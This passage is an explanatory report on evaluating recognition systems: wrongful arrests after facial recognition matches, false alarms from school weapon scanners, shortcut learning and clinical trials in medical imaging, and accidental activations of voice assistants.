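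Lipps's lawsuit, described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, alleges that no bank employee had identified her and that she did not look like the woman in the banks' security footage, who lacked her neck tattoo. The city acknowledged errors in March 2026. The police chief at the time said officers had wrongly believed that the software had also analysed the footage, when it had searched only the photograph on the card, according to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), which relays an ABC News report. Even a correct match would have shown only whose picture was on the card, not who had used it. Bank records that placed Lipps in Tennessee during the thefts eventually cleared her, and police could have looked for them before the arrest.

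A man was suspected of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A sheriff's office employee ran grainy pictures of him through a face search, which returned Robert Dillon with a similarity score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup, and police arrested him in August 2024, though he lived more than 300 miles away. His lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union say in ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* that police didn't mention in the warrant application that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant or that a search of number-plate cameras had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby.

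In the third case, a private camera system at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned. A police officer arrested him although his driving licence identified him as Killinger. The officer suggested that an employee of the licensing department might have helped him get the licence. A prosecutor could not confirm the match and sent the case to a detective, who watched police video of the banned man and saw that he and Killinger were different people. According to court records cited in Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, the detective was ordered not to write a report on her conclusion.

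A former guard at the casino has sworn that up to half of the alerts during his shifts were false, including some with similarity scores of 100%. The casino's security director put the share of false alerts at about 10%.

### Why human review did not prevent them

In each case, somebody looked at the match before or after the arrest. Some of these people, including the West Fargo police and the Reno detective, recognised without special equipment that the match was weak or false. The officers who made or sought the arrests treated the match as an identification and either didn't look for contrary evidence or explained it away.

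Comparing two faces by eye is also a weaker check than it seems. A search program chooses the people who look most like the suspect, so a reviewer or witness sees a close resemblance even when the match is false. In an invented example, suppose half of a department's matches are correct, and a witness picks the right man from a lineup 80% of the time. If she would pick an innocent stranger only 10% of the time, her choice raises the chance that police have the right man from 50% to 89%. If the innocent man is a look-alike whom she would pick 60% of the time, the chance rises to only 57%. This is why Dillon's lineup added less evidence than police may have thought.

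Useful corroboration must therefore come from something other than the face, such as a bank transaction, a phone's location or a tattoo. Some police rules already require it. The Florence Police Department in Kentucky treats matches only as leads, but one of its detectives is accused of arresting Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 on the basis of a match alone. Osorio had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective can still contest the facts, but at this stage he can't use the immunity that often protects police officers from such suits. The ruling gives departments a stronger reason to enforce their own rules.

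### A crisp packet and a knife

Some schools use software that scans camera footage for guns. On October 20, 2025, a system made by Omnilert flagged a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating crisps after football practice, and the software misidentified the crumpled packet as a gun.

Omnilert's reviewers, like the software, thought the image looked like a gun, and they passed it to the school system's safety staff, who found no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise the alert had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local police. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student and searched him.

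This kind of mistake is hard to avoid because real guns are so rare in schools. Suppose a school has 1,000 students and 180 school days a year, and the software wrongly flags each student once in 10,000 days on average. It will raise about 18 false alerts a year, while most schools will never have a student hold up a gun in front of a camera. Staff who see only false alerts may stop taking them seriously, but sending armed police to every alert puts students in danger.

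Security systems can also miss weapons. Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use electromagnetic sensors and learned software, instead of cameras, to tell weapons from ordinary belongings. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of making false claims about how well the scanners did this. According to the complaint, a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife in 2022 that was later used in a stabbing, and scanners stopped students for carrying harmless things such as laptops and binders. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars it from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

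A school can't choose a sensible setting for such a scanner if the seller has promised that it rarely misses knives or causes needless stops.

### Face recognition in shops

In an earlier case, the FTC alleged in December 2023 that Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had used face recognition without measuring its errors. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used it in hundreds of stores to alert employees to people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. According to the complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed customers, searched them or accused them in front of others. In one store, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

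Many pictures in Rite Aid's database were of poor quality, including some taken from security cameras or employees' phones. A single bad picture can match many strangers. In one five-day period, the system raised more than 900 alerts for one person in over 130 stores across the country. One person could not have visited all those stores in that time, so a simple automatic check could have caught the fault without analysing any faces. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more common in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mostly white ones.

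The FTC faulted Rite Aid for not testing its face recognition system before use, not tracking false alerts and not training employees to expect them. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory researchers know who is in every picture, so they can count misses as well as false matches and compare groups under the same conditions. This let the National Physical Laboratory find a bias that police work alone might not have revealed. But the error rates it measured apply to good photographs and a smaller database.

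Street trials include real crowds, bad light and officers under pressure. Police can count the false alerts, but they can count missed people only if they send volunteers from a test watchlist past the cameras. Error rates from London don't apply to a casino or pharmacy that uses a different program, threshold or set of pictures.

Lawsuits show what people did with a match, which neither kind of test measures. They can't show how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest, because a person arrested by mistake may never learn that software was involved, and a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says that some police avoid recording its use. British police run about 300,000 searches a year on the national database, so if one in 10,000 led to a wrongful arrest, there would be 30 a year.

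British inspectors have suggested that police forces don't collect the data needed to judge how well face recognition works in investigations, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. When the data protection regulator audited the Metropolitan Police in 2026, all three of its urgent recommendations concerned searches made after a crime, although live cameras attract more protest. The government plans a law that would require independent bias tests and a regulator able to halt the use of face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Those tests would cover the software, but to count wrongful arrests, forces would also have to record what officers did after each match and whether the match was correct.

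## Medical imaging: validation at other hospitals and clinical trials

Hospitals usually have better ways than the police to check whether a recognition program was right. A biopsy, a later scan or the course of the illness can confirm or refute its output. Researchers can also randomly assign patients to care with or without the program and see which group does better. Few medical programs have been through such a trial, and much of the evidence comes from retrospective studies, in which researchers run a network on images hospitals already have.

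### The area under the curve

Retrospective studies usually report an area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of ill patients a program flags against the share of healthy patients it flags, at every possible score threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose two patients with pneumonia score 0.8 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These make six pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. The ill patient has the higher score in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so

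AUC = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Like the averaged precision in the ImageNet contest, the AUC hides the choice of threshold.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

External validation means testing a medical model on patients from places that supplied no training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives each network's AUC on X-rays it had not seen in training.

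| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each of the first two networks did worse at the other's hospital than at its own. Both also scored lower in Indiana, but there were only 39 pneumonia cases there, so that difference could be due to chance.

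The 0.931 in the last row overstates the benefit of pooling data. At either hospital separately, the network trained on both was about as good as the one trained there alone. Most of its advantage came from comparing patients across hospitals. Radiologists had reported pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a program could do well by giving every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one.

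We can estimate how well. In the combined test set, about 92% of the pneumonia pictures came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. A random pair therefore has about a 73% chance of consisting of an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH, which this method ranks correctly. In about 25% of pairs both patients come from the same hospital, and the tie counts as half:

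AUC ≈ 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.86

When Zech and his co-authors tried the method, they got 0.861 without using anything in the pictures except their origin.

The network was not told which hospital each image came from, but this could be identified from the image itself. A second network, trained only to name the source, was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right was a strong cue, but not a necessary one. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Scanners and image compression probably leave traces throughout an image.

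To test whether differences in disease rates caused the problem, the researchers built training sets that differed in little besides those rates. When 5% of the images from each hospital showed pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the combined set and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 cases, but the growing gap is good evidence that the network had used the hospital as a shortcut.

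Training a network for a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. The departments had different rates of pneumonia. They also used machines from different makers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

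The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is the study's best-known result, but it exaggerates how much skill the network lost, because the first number didn't fairly measure how well the network found pneumonia. The number of false alarms is a more practical measure. To catch 38 of the 39 cases in Indiana, the network would have needed a threshold so low that it also flagged about 2,900 of the other 3,768 X-rays.

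### Shortcuts in COVID-19 images

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Many had collected X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, called this a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. They found that the networks failed at new hospitals. They also used methods that estimate which parts of an image influence the answer, and found that the networks relied on differences between the sources instead of signs of disease.

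Models that read CT scans, which combine many X-ray views into cross-sections of the body, had similar trouble. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a study in which a model's accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% when researchers tested it on another dataset.

DeGrave and his co-authors also warned that external validation can still miss a shortcut, because another hospital may have the same one. For example, a network might learn that images from portable scanners are more likely to show pneumonia, since doctors use these scanners for patients too ill to move. This pattern holds in many hospitals, so the network could pass an external test while adding little to what the doctor at the bedside already knows.

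A more direct check is to look for the cue itself. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks designed to respond to only one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the rest, the collection contains that shortcut. The networks could do this in COVIDx, an early public collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections made by medical professionals. Carefully selecting images can therefore remove these two cues, but the method finds only cues that somebody has thought to look for.

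### Hidden subgroups

A model with a good AUC at several hospitals may still do badly for one kind of patient. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). One of their examples is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.94 for patients who already had a tube and 0.77 for those who did not.

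Because the AUC counts pairs, the overall figure is an average of the two, weighted by the share s of ill patients who have a tube:

overall AUC = s × 0.94 + (1 − s) × 0.77

With s at 60%, the result is a respectable-looking 0.87, even though the patients with chest tubes have already been diagnosed and doctors need help finding the others. Testing at a second hospital would probably not reveal the model's weakness on patients without tubes, since doctors there use chest tubes too. Somebody has to go through the test images and mark which patients have a tube.

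### A sepsis model built on records

Epic's sepsis model, the earlier example of shift in tabular data, uses hospital records such as vital signs and laboratory results to calculate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

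Part of this gap may exist because the two evaluations defined sepsis differently, so the labels changed as well as the patients. Such a shift is easier to investigate in tabular data than in images. A hospital can list a tabular model's inputs and compare, for example, how often its own doctors order each blood test, but it has no such list for the traces a scanner leaves in an image.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

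An accurate network can still fit badly into a clinic. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. When Google brought its screening network to Thailand, the country had about 4.5 million diabetic patients and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, a process that could take up to 10 weeks. The network could in principle produce a result in less than 10 minutes.

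The system had done well on Thai patients in a retrospective test, described in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). But the 25,326 images in that test were all "gradable", so it left out pictures too poor to judge.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system in 11 clinics and interviewed them. Google had designed the software to reject any image below a certain quality. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*, nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease in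 the image. The software also had to upload each image, and some clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours.

Rejecting bad pictures is a sensible precaution, since the alternative is to guess. But an accuracy figure that leaves them out overstates what the clinic gets. If a system rejects 21% of photographs and is right about 95% of the rest, then

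correct answers on the day = 0.79 × 0.95 ≈ 75%

Moving the quality threshold would exchange rejections for errors. Better lighting would reduce both, and no retraining is needed for that.

Image quality depends on who takes the picture and where. MDedge reported a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care sites were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics had a trained eye photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care.

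Beede and her co-authors studied how the system affected nurses and patients, so their work can't show how often it gave wrong diagnoses. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a second Thai study, measured accuracy in 7,651 patients, with specialists checking every image as a precaution. The system was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened sight. About 32% of the patients got a referral because of signs of disease, unusable images or poor eyesight.

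The network recognised the disease well in real clinics, and most of the difficulties were in getting it usable pictures. The project continued, and Google has since said that its model has supported more than 600,000 screenings. That figure doesn't measure how many people kept their sight because of the model.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

The strongest evidence for medical image recognition comes from a Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the higher-risk ones.

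The software reduced the reading workload by 44%, mostly as a direct result of the design. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader, so each examination needs an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings instead of 2, a saving of 45%.

Saving work is only worthwhile if the radiologists don't miss more cancers. Researchers check this by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled one. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the trial's final results in January 2026:

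| Outcome | With software | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of these cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who got a negative result.

The team designed the trial to show non-inferiority, which here meant ruling out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with standard reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just below 1.20, so the trial met its criterion for non-inferiority.

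The trial did not prove that the software reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and many news reports announced a 12% fall. There were 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without it, a difference of 11. If both methods were equally good, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(82 + 93) ≈ 13.

The 29% increase in cancers found at screening is much too large to be chance, but its effect on the women's health is less certain. The researchers assigned the women at random, so both groups should have had nearly the same number of tumours, yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the group screened with the software and 355 in the other. Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the 65 extra cancers are probably tumours that doctors would otherwise have found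 at the next screening or later, when treatment might have been harder. Others may be growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. Telling them apart requires longer follow-up and ideally a count of deaths.

### What made success possible

The MASAI software worked under favorable conditions. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports that its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from institutions in over ten countries. The characteristics of a single hospital's scanner therefore could not serve as a reliable shortcut. Mammograms are also far more uniform than street scenes or photographs taken in a busy eye clinic, because trained staff position every patient in much the same way.

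The division of labour probably mattered as much. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the software's score mainly determined how much attention each one got. If the software missed a cancer, one radiologist would still read the mammogram instead of two. Also, nobody had to act within a second.

These conditions also limit where the result applies. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* noted that the trial used one type of mammography machine, one software system and mostly experienced radiologists in a single country. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that combined studies from 2015 to 2025, puts the average AUC of software working alone at about 0.89. Its 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall, runs from 0.73 to 0.96,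 so a screening programme can't assume that the software it buys will match the average.

### Other screening studies

Results from other countries are similar, though most come from studies with weaker designs. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and radiologists called back about the same share of women in both groups for more tests. But the radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for.

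Researchers compared results from Denmark's breast cancer screening programme before and after AI software was introduced. Cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Better equipment or a change in who attended could explain some of the improvement. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist with software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists in Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study. It concludes that gains depend on the tool and where it is used in the screening process.

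England is starting a much larger trial, EDITH, which is set to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial should help show whether the Swedish results hold in a second health system.

The evidence for lung cancer is weaker. Software analysed 494,688 routine chest X-rays at 41 hospitals in Hungary, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania between January 2025 and August 2026. Radiologists checked the suspicious ones and sent 4,288 cases for further tests. By the time the researchers presented their results, these tests had confirmed 209 previously undiagnosed cancers. As Origo's *Rejtett tüdődaganatokat talált a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) points out, there was no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 209 cancers doctors would have found without the software.

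Governments don't always wait for trial results before adopting imaging software. England plans to have chest X-ray software in every NHS trust by 2029. *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, the UK government's announcement of the plan, gives as its main figure that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". These figures aren't comparable, because the first covers all scans and the second only the hardest, and neither measures how many cancers radiologists miss.

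### Effects on clinicians

Software may also change how a radiologist judges an image. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

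These numbers show how a loss of accuracy at a new hospital could pass through to the human reader. If the suggestions are right 95% of the time, the inexperienced group would be right in

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77% of cases

If the software's accuracy fell to 80%, the less experienced readers' accuracy would fall to 68%, and the experienced group's would fall from about 80% to 75%. The effect in a hospital may be smaller, because the experiment included far more wrong suggestions than good software would normally make and its readers knew that no patient depended on them. The result still suggests that the MASAI radiologists' experience was important.

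Clinicians who use AI may also lose skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and software can highlight possible ones on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without such software at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres began using it for some patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

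A drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be chance, and it fits the idea that doctors who get used to highlights search less carefully without them. But nobody assigned patients at random to a period or to the software, so the later patients examined without it may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with the software, which is also lower than the rate before its introduction, so something besides lost skill may have changed. The centres also did more colonoscopies in the later period, 1,382 compared with 795, and hurried doctors may miss more. The study covered only 19 doctors, all experienced, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures.

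The result justifies a better study, such as one that randomly assigns doctors to work with or without the software for some months and then tests them all without it. It does not yet provide a good estimate of how much skill doctors lose.

### Recalls of medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked for recalls among 950 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Sixty of them, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common reasons were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation were recalled more often.

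Many AI-enabled devices can be sold in the United States because they resemble an existing product, and this route often doesn't require a trial on patients. Early recalls suggest that a trial would have revealed some of the faults. But the link between skipped validation and recalls is only a correlation, because makers that skip validation may also be careless in other ways. A recall may also have nothing to do with the learned part of a device, since a faulty cable or a display error can prompt one.

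Recalls are an especially poor measure of missed diagnoses. Everyone in the room notices a frozen screen, but if the software and the radiologist both miss a small tumour, the cancer may be discovered two years later, and the hospital may never connect it with the software.

### What each design can prove

These kinds of study differ a lot in how well they show whether a program will help a hospital's patients. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest.

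| Design | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial with follow-up | MASAI | Whether using the program changes patients' results in that setting |
| Prospective study with every case checked | Thai study of 7,651 patients | How accurate the program is in routine work |
| Comparison without random assignment | PRAIM, Denmark, Polish colonoscopies | That results differ, but not for certain why |
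| Retrospective test at other hospitals | Pneumonia in Indiana, Epic's model in Michigan | Whether accuracy survives a change of place |
| Use without a comparison group | Chest X-rays at 41 hospitals | That the program can flag real disease |
| Retrospective test at the same hospital | The pneumonia network's 0.931 | Accuracy on similar data, shortcuts included |

A different purpose would change the order. The interviews in Thailand are not evidence about accuracy, but they revealed the dark rooms and slow connections. A trial might have recorded those problems only as a disappointing average. Researchers who want to know why a network fails will learn more from retrospective experiments than from a trial, because in experiments like those on pneumonia they can change one thing at a time.

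Randomised trials are also slow. MASAI began enrolling women in April 2021, and its interval cancer results came out almost five years later. Software makers release new versions much more often, and a trial of an old version doesn't show how a retrained one will perform. A hospital can check the new version on its own stored mammograms before using it, and keep counting interval cancers once it is in use.

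## Voice assistants: speech tests and unintended activations

A voice assistant at home usually acts on a command before anybody checks it, whereas in the Swedish breast screening trial a radiologist read every mammogram, whatever score the software gave it. The command passes through four stages, each with its own errors. The table shows these stages for the request "Alexa, set the oven timer for fifteen minutes".

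| Stage | What the software does | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-word detection | Monitors all sound for "Alexa" | Misses the word, or detects it when nobody said it |
| Speech recognition | Turns the recording into text | Writes "fifty" instead of "fifteen" |
| Interpretation | Works out what the person wants | Looks for oven timers to buy |
| Action | Starts the timer | Starts it on a speaker in another room |

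### The wake word

The first stage runs on the speaker, so the device doesn't have to send every sound in the house to a company's servers. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020) examined the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo. Its detector for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes. The software gives a confidence score from 0 to 1 that the wake word was spoken. Above 0.57, the speaker wakes, which means its light comes on and it starts sending audio to Amazon. While music is playing or the device is in a call, the threshold falls to 0.43, probably because a voice is harder to pick out then.

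A larger program on the company's servers then checks for the wake word again. If it doesn't detect the word, it stops the recording within a second or two, which can prevent a needless answer. By then the speaker has already uploaded at least one or two seconds of sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the server program also mistakes the sound for the wake word, the upload can easily last 10 seconds or more.

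A looser threshold reduces missed commands but increases false activations. Suppose a family gives 20 commands a day. With a loose threshold, the speaker might miss 2% of them, or two every five days, and wake by mistake once a day. With a strict one, it might miss 10%, or two a day, and wake by mistake once every ten days. People notice a missed command at once, but they may never notice a false activation, so a manufacturer that relies on complaints will probably choose too loose a setting. Google has let users adjust the sensitivity since April 2020.

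The server check also causes the assistant to miss some additional commands, because both programs must detect the wake word. Similarly, a car that brakes only when its camera and radar agree will miss some obstacles that one of them detects.

### How often speakers wake by mistake

Schönherr and her co-authors placed 11 smart speakers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber and played them television shows, news and recordings of people reading aloud. Light sensors detected when a speaker activated. The researchers replayed each passage that seemed to trigger a speaker ten times, and two people checked that nobody in it had said the wake word. The team also played the speakers a day of recordings from real dinner parties. The table gives the number of accidental triggers for the English wake words.

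| Wake word | Television, news and reading (288 hours) | Dinner parties (24 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 197 | 1 |
| Alexa | 99 | 1 |
| Computer | 77 | 3 |
| Amazon | 57 | 10 |
| Echo | 43 | 0 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 16 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 1 |

Television, news and reading aloud accidentally triggered "Alexa" about once every three hours. The researchers played everything twice, so a single playing would probably have caused somewhat fewer triggers. Many triggers sounded like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa", "commuter" for "Computer" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". Six hours of noise without speech triggered none of the speakers. For most wake words, the server check also failed to reject about half of the triggers, but for "Cortana" it failed to reject only 8 of the 197.

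At the dinner parties, the Google speaker activated more often than the one set to "Alexa", although it had done much better on the other recordings. One day of conversation is a small sample, but the result suggests that tests with television may not predict which speaker is best for a particular home.

*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which seven speakers were exposed to 134 hours of Netflix shows, containing more than a million words, while a camera recorded when they lit up. In the US laboratory, the three worst combinations of speaker and wake word each activated by mistake at 51 to 54 different points, or about once every two and a half hours. The study's headline figure of 0.95 false activations per hour comes from one speaker during one show, *Riverdale*.

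Apple's HomePod was among those three, with 51 false activations in 134 hours. In the other experiment it had 8 in 288 hours, a rate about 14 times lower. The rate was probably lower partly because Schönherr and her co-authors counted only triggers that worked again in at least one of ten replays. Most of the triggers that Dubois and his co-authors found worked in less than a quarter of attempts, which makes it hard for owners to learn which words to avoid. The shows, the volume and the software versions also differed between the two experiments.

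Most of these activations were short, with a median of at most about 4 seconds, but one in ten of the HomePod's lasted 10 seconds or more. At the average pace of speech in the shows, that is long enough to record about 22 words.

Characters in the shows also said real wake words. "Computer" appeared 60 times in the subtitles but woke a speaker only 12 times. The researchers suspected that Amazon had designed its devices to ignore the word when nobody was addressing them. A viewer would not want a speaker to answer a television character, so the other 48 cases may not be errors.

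### Recorded conversations and two settlements

In July 2019 the *Guardian* published the claims of a man whose job was to listen to Siri recordings and judge whether the assistant had activated correctly. According to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*, he said accidental activations routinely captured sensitive conversations. Amid an uproar over such reports, many companies paused human review of recordings.

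Users then sued Apple, alleging that Siri had recorded them when they had not called it and that Apple had shared their private conversations with third parties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025). Apple agreed to pay $95 million, and a federal judge gave final approval in September 2025. Apple continued to deny "any and all alleged wrongdoing and liability", as quoted in Axios' *Apple reaches $95 million settlement in Siri lawsuit. What to know* (2025). Owners could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices. Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*.

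Google agreed to a similar settlement of $68 million. The plaintiffs alleged that Google Assistant recorded people who had not said "Hey Google" or "OK Google", and that Google used the recordings to help personalise advertising (Thubron, *Google agrees to $68 million settlement in voice assistant eavesdropping lawsuit*). Google denied wrongdoing. The claims period closed on August 27, 2026, and the court scheduled a final approval hearing for October 1 (Levine, 2026, *Google Assistant $68M Settlement*).

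A judge who approves a settlement decides that its terms are fair without ruling on whether the allegations are true. The experiments show that speakers do wake by mistake and upload what people are saying, which supports one part of the plaintiffs' case. They didn't test whether anybody used such recordings for advertising, so that claim remains unproven.

Google has said that its assistant doesn't transmit or store audio while idle, according to BetaNews' *Google agrees to $68m settlement over Google Assistant recording claims*. This is compatible with the experiments, because the assistant is no longer idle after a false activation, even though nobody in the room has spoken to it.

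### Counting wrong words

Once the speaker is awake, the usual measure of its speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the person actually said. Suppose someone says "set the oven timer for fifteen minutes", and the software writes "set oven timer for fifty minutes now". It left out "the", replaced "fifteen" and added "now", so the word error rate is 3/7, or about 43%. The formula gives the three errors equal weight, although only "fifty" would set the timer for too long.

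The rate can also exceed 100%. If someone says "stop" and the software writes "stop it now", it has added two words to a one-word command, which is a rate of 200%.

### Differences between speakers

The best-known comparison between groups, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), is now mostly of historical interest. It used interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans to test recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser had the lowest error rates (27% and 15%) and Apple's had the highest (45% and 23%). If a transcript is useless when at least half its words are wrong, 23% of the transcripts for Black speakers were useless, compared with 1.6% for white speakers.

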